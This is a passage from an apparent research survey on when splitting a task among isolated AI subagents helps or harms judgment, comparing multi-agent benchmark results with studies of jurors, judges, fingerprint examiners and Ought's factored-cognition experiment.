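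When the model's isolated answers disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé then had it write out eight moves at a time, in some runs from the current board and in others from the one before it, and counted each run's answer for the current step as a vote. This raised the success rate for n = 13 from zero to 76%. Another model, GPT-5.2, got its hardest step right half the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier. The earlier board held no further information about the correct move, so screening off can't explain the difference. A designer therefore has to test whether the agent can answer correctly from the brief, as well as whether the brief contains the information it needs.

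### Findings with a common cause

Diagnosis is harder to divide, because several findings may have the same cause. Suppose a traveller has a fever and joint pain, and a pipeline has one agent judge whether she has malaria and another judge whether she has dengue. In this invented example, 20% of travellers have malaria and 10% have dengue, independently of each other. Either disease always causes fever, and 5% of travellers with neither disease also have a fever. Joint pain affects 80% of people with dengue and 10% of everyone else, whether or not they have malaria.

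An agent whose brief mentions only the fever should be 63% confident that the patient has malaria. If it also learns about the joint pain, its confidence should fall to 33%. Joint pain by itself is not evidence for or against malaria, but it makes dengue much more likely, and dengue would explain the fever. The fever alone therefore doesn't screen off the joint pain from malaria.

The method used for the jammed gauge also works here. Given the fever, the malaria agent reports a 20% chance of malaria if the traveller has dengue and an 83% chance if she doesn't, and the joint pain changes neither figure. The dengue agent, which is given both symptoms, reports a 79% chance of dengue. The assembler weights the malaria agent's two answers by the chances that she does and doesn't have dengue, and gets 0.79 × 0.20 + 0.21 × 0.83, or about 33%, which is the correct probability of malaria.

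A priority rule would answer the dengue question first and put only the verdict, "dengue: yes", in the malaria agent's brief. That agent would then report 20%, because the verdict leaves out the 21% chance that the fever has another explanation. The order of questions is right, but the next brief has to include the uncertainty in the earlier answer.

### Which tasks favour division

Most tasks given to AI agents don't come with known probabilities or complete rules. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rougher test. Each step of an agent's work is a point in a graph, and an arrow connects an earlier step to a later one if deleting the earlier step from the agent's history would make the later action worse by more than a set threshold. An arrow whose removal would split the graph in two, called a bridge edge, marks a good place to hand work to another agent, because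 only one result has to pass between the two parts.

Like Simon's "nearly", the threshold lets weak dependencies go uncounted. The method may also miss a strong dependency if the history contains the same fact twice. Deleting either copy alone would do no harm, so neither would get an arrow, even though an agent that lost both would fail.

Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with three existing methods for dividing work and with their own method, SAIGE, which creates a new agent only where it predicts a bridge edge. These are the scores with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

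| Type of task | Single agent | Three existing methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| Writing a software library | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday tasks | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |

The existing methods did worse than a single agent on both kinds of programming task, but most did better on research and everyday tasks. The results were similar with GPT-5.6 Luna, except that SAIGE also did slightly worse than the single agent on software libraries.

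Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to programming tasks having fewer bridge edges. This structural explanation fits the intermediate position, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the scores. They looked for this explanation after the experiments, and they illustrate the step-by-step dependencies with only one run from each of two benchmarks. Programming also differs from research in many other ways, and the scores reflect the overhead of handing work between agents as well as any change in the agents' judgments.

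The everyday tasks had an average of 2.82 bridge edges each, so cutting a task at all of them would produce about four parts. SAIGE scored highest, 71.8, when it could use at most four agents, which matches that number of parts. It scored 62.5 with a limit of two agents and 64.0 with a limit of six.

One failure came from a single missing dependency. The task involved making the game *Doom* run on a simulated processor, and the correct build settings depended on how the simulator laid out its memory. The predicted graph left out that connection, so the agent building the program never learned about the memory layout. It kept adjusting settings that weren't causing the problem, while the agent testing the program kept asking for new builds.

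### Finding the division

A confirmation holist can accept this and still object that finding the right division may require solving the problem first. Yuan and colleagues concede that the true bridge edges are known only once the work is complete. SAIGE's predictions of these edges for everyday tasks scored 0.66 out of 1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, the researchers supplied both the steps and the strategy. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* leaves open whether some important problems have no such division, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

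One of Simon's examples helps to answer the holist. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and a burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts on average. The burglar can divide the problem this way without knowing the combination, but has to know that the clicks are reliable. Someone who has opened other safes of the same model may already know this.

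Simon says that two things guide people's search for solutions, previous experience and feedback from the attempts themselves. Courts rely on experience when they treat validity and breach as separate issues, since lawyers have learned from earlier cases which documents usually bear on each. A pipeline designer can collect similar experience by taking a sample of, say, 200 finished lawsuits and comparing the answers to each subquestion with and without the whole file. This requires reading those 200 files in full, but not every later one.

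Experience helps less when new cases differ from old ones. Yuan and colleagues also tested a version of SAIGE that fixed its division of the task before starting work. With up to four agents, this lowered the score by 0.3 points on research reports, which had fairly uniform structures, but by 2.9 points on everyday tasks, which varied more. Some risk remains even if new lawsuits resemble the old ones. If the two answers matched in all 200 old lawsuits, the designer could be 95% confident only that they would differ in fewer than about 1.5% of similar cases.

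The record of solved problems may also be unrepresentative. Simon suggests that we may largely fail to observe or understand complex systems that are not nearly decomposable. If so, the problems people have solved will tend to be the ones that were easy to divide, and a designer who learns only from those will expect new problems to be easier to divide than they are.

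## What people judge differently when they see the whole case

Hiding the rest of a case from an agent can keep out evidence as well as bias, so whether it helps depends on what the hidden material contains and how people use it. Psychologists and legal researchers have studied both, though usually for other purposes.

The ideal experiment would ask the same people the same subquestion with and without the whole problem. It would also use questions with known answers, so that researchers could tell whether a changed answer was an improvement or an error. Most researchers have managed only part of this.

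### Arguments about film reviews

Ought ran its 2020 test of factored cognition on reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert, in practice an Ought employee, read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One example was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then made the best case for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims that were each supported by short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine the argument.

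Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps. Some judges read a subclaim with the quotations for and against it and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others read the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was, assuming all the subclaims were true. Ought called this kind of argument a depth-2 tree. In a depth-1 tree, the quotations supported the main claim directly, and at depth 0 the judges saw only the claim.

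Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. Participants made 2,722 judgments, 1,552 of them about the 207 steps in the depth-2 trees. At depth 0, where participants saw only the claim, the median credence was 50% for both true and false claims. When participants had to guess, they were right about only 20 of the original 51 claims.

To combine the judgments, Ought accepted a main claim only if every step in its tree passed. A step passed if a chosen percentile of its judges' credences was above a chosen threshold. At the 50th percentile, the median judge decides. At the first percentile, the most sceptical judge comes close to having a veto. These are three of the settings for depth-2 trees:

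| Percentile | Threshold | Precision (accepted claims that were true) | Recall (true claims accepted) | Accuracy (all claims judged correctly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The first row makes the method look better than it is, because Ought chose that setting after seeing the data, as the one that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. The same search gave an accuracy of 55% at depth 0, where the judges had no evidence. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The isolated judges therefore probably detected some bad arguments, but we can't tell from this experiment how reliably they would detect new ones.

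The best setting also depended on the sceptics among the judges. On average, seven or eight people judged each depth-2 step, and they often disagreed widely. Most steps had a mean credence above 50%, even when the claim was false. A pipeline that sent each step to one agent would usually have got a more trusting judgment than the sceptics gave.

### Evidence that did not fit in the brief

Ought then looked for the causes of the errors at the second setting, where it counted nine false claims that passed and twelve true claims that failed. (Those counts imply an accuracy of 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 that Ought reports.)

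In one tree, the false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The critic was using "kids" and "brats" for immature people in their twenties, as is clear from other parts of the review, which mention, for instance, that one of them is a college graduate. A judge who had only the two quotations could reasonably think the activists were teenagers.

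Ought writes that many claims were more than 60% likely given the quotation alone but less than 10% likely given the whole review. These figures are illustrative and do not come from judges who rated claims both ways, with and without the rest of the review. A fall from 60% to 10% moves the odds from 3 to 2 in favour to 9 to 1 against, so the rest of the review must be 13.5 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true.

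The second expert had read the review and could have supplied the missing evidence, but a judge saw at most 200 characters of rebuttal quotations. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough, but in other cases the clues were scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. So even if an orchestrator can predict exactly what an agent will misunderstand, a short extract may not be enough to correct the misunderstanding. Ought suggested letting the second expert write a rebuttal such as "the activists have left school". That would fit in the brief, but someone would have to check whether it was true.

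True claims also failed, and in six of the twelve trees where this happened, the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect to convey in a few short quotations. For example, a paragraph in one film review describes how a woman called Ruth puts up with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a man whose truck spews smoke, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole is positive about the film, but a reader can't tell much about the film's quality from any single sentence.

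But better briefs would not have prevented every error. Another false claim said that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the film was political and the reviewer was excited that it was spreading. None of them showed that the reviewer was glad about the politics, and the reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic view of history. The judges could have noticed this gap from the material they had. Ought listed overlooked gaps in the evidence as a cause of eight of the nine false positives, and ambiguous or figurative quotations as a cause of three.

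Nobody judged the same steps with the whole review available, so the experiment did not measure context invariance. Ought plotted the judges' credences beside those of each tree's author, who had read the review, and the authors were more confident that the false claims were false. But the authors were different people from the judges, and they had written the claims to be false. Ought also excluded judgments from participants who reported that seeing other steps of the same tree had contaminated their view. This made sense for Ought's purposes, but those participants could have shown how a little context affects judgments.

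The experiment had a standard of correctness, the expert's reading of the review, but it was imperfect. When Ought rechecked the errors, it decided that the truth of the main claim was ambiguous in five of the twelve false negatives, and that the claim was not necessarily false in three of the nine false positives.

### The same questions before and during a lawsuit

In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999), the psychologist Keith Holyoak and the legal scholar Dan Simon came closer to asking the same people the same questions with and without the context of a case. They looked for coherence shifts, in which people's judgments on the parts of a case move towards agreement with the conclusion they favour.

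In their invented case, a software company called Quest sues a shareholder, Jack Smith, for libel. After Smith posted a negative message about Quest online, the company's share price collapsed and it went bankrupt. The two sides disagree on six points: whether the message was well founded, whether it caused the collapse, whether Smith acted out of spite, whether he broke a company rule, whether the law should regulate speech on the Internet, and whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

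Before the students heard about Quest, they answered separate questions on the same six issues, each about an unrelated company, person or policy. They rated their agreement from −5 to 5. A few minutes later they read the case, gave a verdict and answered the questions again, this time about Quest and Smith. Holyoak and Simon converted the ratings into a score for how far each student agreed with Quest. The main analysis covered 48 students:

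| Verdict | Mean score before reading the case | Mean score after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| For Quest (26 students) | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| For Smith (22 students) | −0.20 | −1.56 |

The gap could have grown even if students reasoned only from premises to conclusion, because those who happened to find Quest's arguments convincing would decide for Quest. The links between the six points are better evidence that the verdict affected the premises. Holyoak and Simon calculated 21 correlations among the points and the verdict. Before the students read the case, only 2 were significantly positive, meaning larger than chance would usually produce. Afterwards, 20 were. For example, students who thought Smith's message was unfounded then also tended to think that the Internet resembled a newspaper, though neither belief is a reason for the other.

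The students may have been justifying a decision they had already made. To test this, Holyoak and Simon told 30 students to wait for another judge's ruling before giving their verdict, and asked for their ratings in the meantime. The ratings had already shifted, and they did not shift significantly further after the verdict. However, these students had just said which way they were leaning, and 24 of the 30 later decided for that side, so many of them may have made up their minds before giving their verdict.

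Holyoak and Simon designed the case to be ambiguous, so the students' verdicts can't be checked against a correct one. The students still seem overconfident. Three quarters of them chose one of the top two levels on a five-point scale when asked how sure they were that they had reached the best possible verdict. If one verdict was correct, at most 26 of the 48 students reached it.

In a second experiment, nineteen students rated the separate questions, judged the case a week later, and after another week tried to recall their original ratings. Their recalled ratings could then be checked against the originals. Those who had decided for Smith had originally given ratings that averaged −0.30, but the ratings they recalled averaged −1.32. Those who had decided for Quest recalled their ratings accurately on average. With so few students, the difference between the groups' recalled ratings fell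 just short of statistical significance.

### When the shift might be good reasoning

The third experiment allows a firmer conclusion about causes, because Holyoak and Simon assigned the students to different versions of the case. Half of the 64 students read that Smith had a history of honest, constructive criticism of companies, and the other half read that he had a history of unscrupulous manipulation. Of the students who read the bad history, 78% decided for Quest, compared with 28% of those who read the good one. The two groups began with similar scores on the points other than motive, at −0.27 and 0.01. After the verdict, those scores were 0.93 with the bad history and −0.71 with the good one.

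Some of this shift was probably reasonable. Smith's past is evidence about whether his message was well founded, since a manipulator is more likely to post something baseless. It's harder to see how his past bears on whether the message or bad management ruined Quest, but the groups also differed significantly on that question.

The clearest sign of bias would be an effect on people's judgments of whether the Internet resembles a newspaper or whether the law should regulate online speech, because Smith's character has nothing to do with either. The groups moved apart in the expected direction on both questions, but the difference between them after the verdict was not statistically significant. Dan Simon and colleagues (2004) later summarized the experiment as showing a shift in all the other inferences, even unrelated ones. The original figures support that claim better for the causes of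 Quest's collapse than for these two questions.

*The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports shifts like those in the Quest case in another complicated legal case. They appeared whether the researchers varied the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof, and across participants with different attitudes. When participants changed the decision they preferred, their evaluation of the facts changed too. Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, argues that this process makes the chosen verdict seem better supported than it is, and that courts make systematic errors because their rules don't account for it.

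These shifts also weaken the mathematical argument for voting on premises, which assumes that a voter's errors on different premises are independent. If voters adjust their view of each premise to suit a verdict, those who favor the wrong verdict will tend to be wrong about several premises at once.

### Trials that hide the injury

In an ordinary civil trial, the jury hears all the evidence before deciding whether the defendant is liable and how much they owe. Some courts instead separate the trial, so the jury decides liability before hearing how badly the plaintiff was hurt. They worry that jurors who have seen a terrible injury will find a defendant negligent even if they took reasonable care.

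Greene and Bornstein (2000) review the research. In an early study of federal courts in northern Illinois, Zeisel and Callahan found that defendants won 79% of separated trials but only 42% of ordinary ones. However, the two kinds of trial may have involved different kinds of dispute. Greene (2009) points out in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* that data from actual cases don't allow conclusions about cause and effect.

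Horowitz and Bordens (1990) removed that problem by giving mock juries the same evidence about a toxic chemical and varying only how they divided the trial. Most juries that heard everything together found for the plaintiffs, while most juries in separated trials found for the defendant. The juries that heard everything used all of it to decide each issue, especially whether the chemical could cause such illnesses in general, which had the most ambiguous testimony. When they did find for the plaintiffs, though, they awarded less on average than juries in separated trials.

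Knowing about the plaintiff's injury could make jurors more confident that the defendant was at fault, or it could lower the confidence they require before making the defendant pay. In a 1998 study, Bornstein found that mock jurors were more likely to hold a defendant liable when the plaintiff had a severe injury, but this effect almost disappeared if they had no power to award damages. If the injury had simply convinced them that the defendant was careless, it should have done so whether or not they could award money. Bornstein concluded that they wanted to compensate the plaintiff or punish the defendant.

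As in the Quest case, nobody knows the correct verdict here, but the law provides a different standard. If the severity of an injury is irrelevant to liability, a jury that would change its verdict because of it has made a mistake, even if nobody knows which verdict was right. This standard works only when severity is irrelevant. The depth of a burn, for example, may help show how hot a drink was, and hiding the injury would then remove evidence about whether the café was careless.

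Jurors do not always mix the issues. One study in Greene and Bornstein's review found no relation between the severity of an injury and whether the plaintiff won on liability, although severity strongly predicted the size of the award. In another, mock jurors gave the same compensation whether or not they had already heard about the defendant's wealth and bad conduct, which are relevant only to punitive damages (extra money awarded to punish the defendant). However, separating the issues had the unintended effect of raising punitive damages, possibly because jurors in separated trials heard the evidence of misconduct just before setting the amount.

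Separating decisions can also make juries more consistent. In *Separating Compensatory and Punitive Damage Award Decisions by Trial Bifurcation* (Shea Adams and Bourgeois, 2006), 59 groups of five to seven jurors decided the same product liability case. Compensation varied less between groups when they decided it separately from punitive damages, and extremely high awards were less common. Every group heard the same case, so at most one amount could be right, though nobody knew which. Less variation therefore means less error, unless the average also moved away from the right amount.

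### Separate questions without hidden evidence

With a special verdict form, jurors hear the whole case and then answer separate questions, such as whether the defendant committed the act, whether it was negligent and whether it caused the harm. The judge derives the outcome from their answers. This is the premise-based procedure with full information, whereas a separated trial also restricts what the jurors know.

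Greene and Bornstein found only three experiments on how such forms affect verdicts or awards. In one, mock jurors with an ordinary form were nearly twice as likely to favour the plaintiff as those who answered separate questions. In another, the form did not affect liability, but jurors who answered separate questions awarded more compensation. The third found no change in the total award when jurors set amounts for items such as lost income before adding them up. If the first result is typical, some of the effect of a separated trial may come from dividing the question rather than from hiding evidence. To find out, a researcher would have to compare three versions of the same trial, one with an ordinary form, one with separate questions, and one separated.

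Jurors may also consider facts that are hidden from them. When jurors set damages, judges often tell them nothing about lawyers' fees or taxes. In a 1989 study that Greene and Bornstein cite, 20% of jurors said they had considered that the plaintiff would have to pay lawyers, and 12% mentioned taxes. Agents in a pipeline may likewise guess at the case behind their subquestion, and a wrong guess could mislead them more than the file would have.

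Courts can also tell jurors a fact and explain why it shouldn't affect their decision. In American antitrust cases, the court automatically triples the compensation that the jury sets. Diamond and Casper found that mock jurors who knew this awarded less than those who didn't, partly to avoid giving the plaintiff a windfall. Jurors who also heard the reason for the tripling reduced their awards less. An explanation can therefore reduce a fact's influence without leaving jurors to guess, as hiding the fact can.

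Jurors may also need the whole story to understand the questions. In the 1986 Woburn trial, families of leukaemia victims in a Massachusetts town accused two companies of poisoning the water supply, and the judge divided the trial into parts. *The Argument Against Polyfurcation of Complex Trials* contends that this caused more confusion than it prevented, because jurors had to answer very narrow questions without understanding the events behind them. Pacelle (1986), in *Contaminated Verdict*, also blames the judge's confusing questions for an incoherent verdict. These criticisms are plausible, but no other jury heard the case undivided, and jurors might have found four months of testimony about groundwater and disease confusing in any format.

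### Threshold questions

Before a court considers whether a plaintiff is right, it may have to decide separately whether the plaintiff is entitled to sue, a threshold question called standing. A judge who thinks the claim is good may be tempted to find that the plaintiff has standing.

Staudt (2004) used statistical models to study federal decisions on standing in cases about government spending. When precedent was clear and higher courts supervised effectively, judges followed the law and their decisions were predictable. Otherwise, their decisions were more likely to reflect their personal ideologies. *The Nature of Circuit Court Gatekeeping Decisions* (2024) reports that threshold decisions in federal appeals courts depended on the law of the circuit, the status of the litigants, the lower court's decision and, sometimes, ideology.

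This pattern could arise because judges let their view of the merits affect the threshold question, or because judges with different ideologies disagree about standing itself, for example about how readily courts should hear complaints against the government. Every judge in these cases knew what the dispute was about, so there are no judgments of standing made without that knowledge for comparison. Ideology mattered more where precedent was unclear, and in those cases there may be no agreed answer by which to call a decision wrong.

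Even so, Staudt found that a precise rule and the prospect of review were associated with decisions that followed the law, even though the judges could see the whole case. A designer who worries about bias when writing a brief might therefore try making the standard clearer and having another agent review the answer before hiding the file.

### Fingerprint examiners and a false story

Fingerprint examiners have a narrower job than judges, which is to compare a print from a crime scene with one from a known person and say whether the two match. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match in real casework about five years earlier. The examiners didn't know this. They were told that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and that they should ignore this and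 judge only the prints. Three now said that the prints did not match, one said there wasn't enough information to decide, and one again declared a match.

This study comes close to a direct test of context invariance, because each examiner judged the same prints twice. The test was small and had no group that re-examined old prints without the story, so some of the examiners might have changed their answers anyway. The researchers also had to compare each new verdict with the examiner's own earlier one rather than with a known correct answer, because the prints came from casework and not from volunteers whose identity they knew.

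Although the story was false, anyone who believed that the FBI's match was a mistake had good reason to doubt that the prints matched. But a court wants the examiner to report only what the prints show, so that it can combine that report with the other evidence. If the examiner's answer already reflects the rest of the case, the court will count that evidence twice, as could happen with the insurer's letter. So it can be right to hide relevant information from an examiner, provided that someone else takes it into account later.

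### Cases judged one at a time

In the examples so far, the hidden context was the rest of a single case. People may also need to see other cases, particularly when they have to answer in dollars or on some other scale. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2002), Sunstein, Kahneman, Schkade and Ritov argue that people who judge cases separately can produce a pattern of answers that they would reject if they saw all the answers together.

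In one example from Sunstein and his colleagues, people set punitive damages for a physical injury and for a financial loss. They tended to set a higher amount for the financial loss when they judged a single case, but a higher amount for the injury when they judged the two together. Sunstein and his colleagues' explanation is that people compare a case judged alone with others of the same kind. A large fraud looks bad beside other frauds, while a moderate injury looks mild beside other injuries. People ask whether hurting someone is worse than taking a company's money only when they see the two cases together.

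Neither case has a correct dollar amount, so we can't say which awards were mistaken. The people who made them do provide a standard of a kind, because anyone who ranks the injury above the fraud after seeing both has reason to be unhappy with a system that ranks them the other way round. The students in the Quest case had no such reason to prefer their later ratings to their earlier ones.

A pipeline could make the same mistake when it asks separate agents to rate things that it will later compare. Suppose a manufacturer has one agent rate the seriousness of a scratched casing from 0 to 10, and another do the same for a slow brake. The first answers 7, because the scratch is deep for a scratch, and the second answers 5, because the brake is only slightly slow. The manufacturer therefore repairs the casing first. Neither agent needed more information about its own fault. The orchestrator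 could have given both agents the same few examples from other categories, with fixed ratings, so that they used the scale in the same way.

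## What language models answer with and without the whole question

Psychologists can't easily ask someone the same question twice, because people remember their first answer. A language model normally starts each new conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so a researcher can ask it the same subquestion hundreds of times, with and without the rest of the problem. Most researchers have instead compared how well whole systems perform with and without dividing the task. A system's final answer can change because an agent judged something differently, but also because information was lost between agents or an agent misunderstood its task.

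### Shared and fresh contexts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made an early direct comparison in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They had a model answer questions by breaking them into subquestions, using two methods. In the shared method, the model wrote the subquestions and their answers in one context (the text available to it when it answers), below the original question. In the isolated method, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context, without the original question, and then used those answers to settle the original question. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model wrote subquestions about when each band formed and answered them with 1996 and 2004.

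The model had the same base as Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model of 2023. Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave it 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four tests, 1,200 in all:

| Test | Correct, shared context | Correct, fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| StrategyQA (questions with unstated steps) | 88.0% | 83.0% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 90.3% | 85.7% |
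| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| Average | 85.6% | 81.8% |

Fresh contexts lowered accuracy on every test, but they also made the model less susceptible to misleading features of the prompt. When the user said they thought a wrong answer was correct, accuracy fell by 29.1 percentage points with the shared method and by 9.2 with the isolated one. When "A" was the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt, accuracy fell by 2.8 points with the shared method and rose by 2.1 with the isolated one, a gain the researchers attribute to noise. Averaged over the two features, accuracy fell by 16.0 and 3.6 points, and the suggested answer accounts for about four-fifths of the difference between the methods.

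On these figures, the shared method is 3.8 points more accurate without a misleading suggestion and about 16 points less accurate with one. The isolated method would therefore get more questions right overall if more than about one in five included a misleading suggestion. This calculation leaves out correct suggestions, which would probably help the shared method more.

The isolated method still lost 9.2 points because it hid the suggestion only while the model answered the subquestions. The suggestion was in the model's context when it wrote the subquestions and when it combined the answers. A pipeline whose orchestrator reads everything has the same weakness, since a biased orchestrator can write leading questions or ignore unexpected answers.

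The experiment can't show how often isolation changed the answer to a subquestion, because the two methods differed in other ways. With the shared method, the model wrote one subquestion, answered it, and could then use that answer when writing the next. With the isolated method, it began with a list of subquestions and revised the list between rounds of answers. The instructions and the way the model reached its final answer also differed. The two methods could therefore produce different subquestions, and the researchers did not compare answers to the same subquestion.

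Some of the lost accuracy probably came from badly written subquestions. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense on its own, got no useful answer, and repeated it without correcting it. It might have answered a clearer subquestion just as well in a fresh context.

Isolation did make the final answer depend more on the subanswers. Without that dependence, improving the subanswers would do little to improve the final answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted a mistake into one step of the model's reasoning and had it continue from there. The final answer changed for 33.6% of questions when the model answered each subquestion in a fresh context, 28.7% when the subquestions shared a context, and only 9.6% when the model reasoned step by step without subquestions.

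### Newer systems with separate contexts

Some recent systems isolate subagents just as strictly. In *Hermes* (2026), a subagent never sees the original problem, and the agent that assigned its task sees only its report. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that whether such designs help depends heavily on the task. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models that included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and overall budget.

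On financial analysis, a single agent scored 0.349 on average and a team with an orchestrator scored 0.631, which is 80.8% higher. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a single agent scored 0.568, a team with an orchestrator scored 0.282, and a team of agents that did not communicate scored 0.170, which is 70% lower than the single agent's score. Yuan and colleagues compared command-line work with everyday tasks and found that the results also depended on the task, though the differences were smaller.

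Neither result shows that separating the agents changed their judgment. Making a wall in Minecraft requires looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. An orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. A single agent found the recipe in one step, and every agent could already see the inventory, so the team spent much of its budget on coordination. This could lower the score even if every agent answered as it would have with the whole task in view. In the financial tasks, the team may have scored higher because agents working in parallel could search more sources and gather more evidence.

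*AOrchestra* tested the content of the brief more directly. On 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, it gave sub-agents an instruction alone, the main agent's entire context, or the orchestrator's selection from that context. Sub-agents given the selection scored highest. According to the paper, those with only an instruction lacked details from earlier steps, while irrelevant material made those with the entire context less reliable. The ranking is uncertain with so few questions, but it suggests that a designer can give an agent too much context as well as too little.

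How carefully someone writes a brief may matter as much as its length. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for an agent to use a package of written instructions for a particular kind of work. The agent could read the package in its own context or pass the work to a fresh subagent that had the package. Packages written by people rarely specified what a subagent should receive and return, and with these, every model did at least as well reading the package in the main context as using a subagent. Fresh subagents did better with new packages that specified both.

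The two sets of packages also differed in content, so the specifications may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers made the new packages from successful attempts at the same benchmark tasks, so the new briefs drew on knowledge of what each part needed. An orchestrator facing an unfamiliar problem would lack that knowledge. The results cover only the 64 of the 87 tasks for which this method worked.

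### Misunderstood briefs and lost findings

In the preprint *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), Rong He tries to estimate how often a brief fails, using 1,012 records from a public collection of multi-agent runs. The collection has labels for fourteen kinds of failure. Several concern misalignment between agents, such as an agent drifting from its task or ignoring what another agent told it.

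The labels show whether misalignment occurred somewhere in a run, but not which brief caused it. He's model therefore assumes that every brief has the same independent chance q of going off target, and that each software framework has its own baseline rate of failure, α. The chance that a run with h briefs has the label is then

1 − (1 − α)(1 − q)ʰ.

The best fit gives a q of about 6%, or one brief in sixteen. At that rate, ignoring the baseline, a run with ten briefs has about a 47% chance of at least one going off target.

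The estimate is fragile because separating q from α requires frameworks in which the number of briefs varies from run to run, and according to the preprint, essentially only one framework does this. Runs that go wrong also tend to last longer and contain more briefs, which makes q look higher than it is. Counting only derailed tasks and ignored input as misalignment lowers the estimate to 2.3% of briefs.

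Even a precise figure would not measure context invariance. If an agent asked to find the delivery date reported the order date, the label would record a failure. It wouldn't show whether the same agent would have found the right date given the whole lawsuit. Nor would it identify an agent that answered the right question but would have answered differently in context.

He measures lost information separately. When a search returned a single result, a research agent's next turn mentioned that result 57.1% of the time. The preprint treats this as the share of findings that survive each summary. On that assumption, adding a layer of agents loses about 43% of findings, or 46% if misunderstood briefs are included. This probably overstates the loss, because an agent should leave out useless results.

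Keeping everything in one context also loses information. Agents that found four times as many sources used only about 2.3 times as many. So a researcher comparing an in-context answer with an isolated one shouldn't assume that the agent used everything in its context.

The "integrity" in the preprint's title refers to a benefit of dividing the work. If a task produces 100 findings and ten agents each summarise ten of them, the top agent reads ten summaries instead of 100 findings. There are then fewer chances for a false finding to enter the one context that lasts for the whole task.

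### When a handoff pays for itself

If long contexts make an agent less reliable and handoffs lose information, a designer needs to know which does more harm. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, built a mathematical model of this trade-off and tested it on ledgers. The agent reads one transaction at a time and reports the new balance. Some transactions cite an earlier one by number instead of stating an amount, so the agent must find the amount in its context or in a note from the previous agent.

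In their model, the cost of a step is the negative natural logarithm of its chance of success, so a step that succeeds 99% of the time costs about 0.01. If steps fail independently, the costs simply add up. Suppose the cost of a step rises by λ for each token in the context (a token is a word or part of a word), and each transaction adds k tokens. An agent that hands over after every transaction leaves a note of s tokens, and each handoff costs h in lost information. Over L transactions, a chain of fresh agents then does better than a single agent when

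L > 2(h + λs) / (λk).

In the illustration, each transaction adds 400 tokens, a note has 300 tokens, λ is 0.000005 and h is 0.02. The right-hand side is then 21.5, so the chain does better from 22 transactions on. If extra context did not make the agent less reliable, λ would be zero. The single agent would then gain nothing from a fresh start and would still avoid every handoff, so dividing a ledger of any length would not be worthwhile.

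Anchan and Sen then ran the task with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Its failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000. For the divided system, a new agent took over every five transactions. These are the shares of 100 ledgers at each length that ended with the correct balance:

| Transactions | One agent | New agent every five transactions |
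|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The mathematical model correctly predicted which system would do better at all three ledger lengths tested. It also predicted that a single agent would do better on ledgers of fewer than ten transactions, but the experiment included none that short. The estimated loss in performance from a handoff was 0.036, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so the experiment didn't establish that handoffs reduce performance. With a language model that handles long contexts better, ledgers would have to be longer for dividing the work to help.

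One part of this work comes close to testing context invariance. To measure the effect of a handoff, Anchan and Sen had the model process twelve transactions and then gave it the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once in a new one that started from a handoff note. The model failed on 5.2% of transactions with the whole conversation and 2.0% with a medium-length note, even though the conversation contained everything in the note. These figures exclude percentage fees, which go wrong whenever an earlier balance was wrong.

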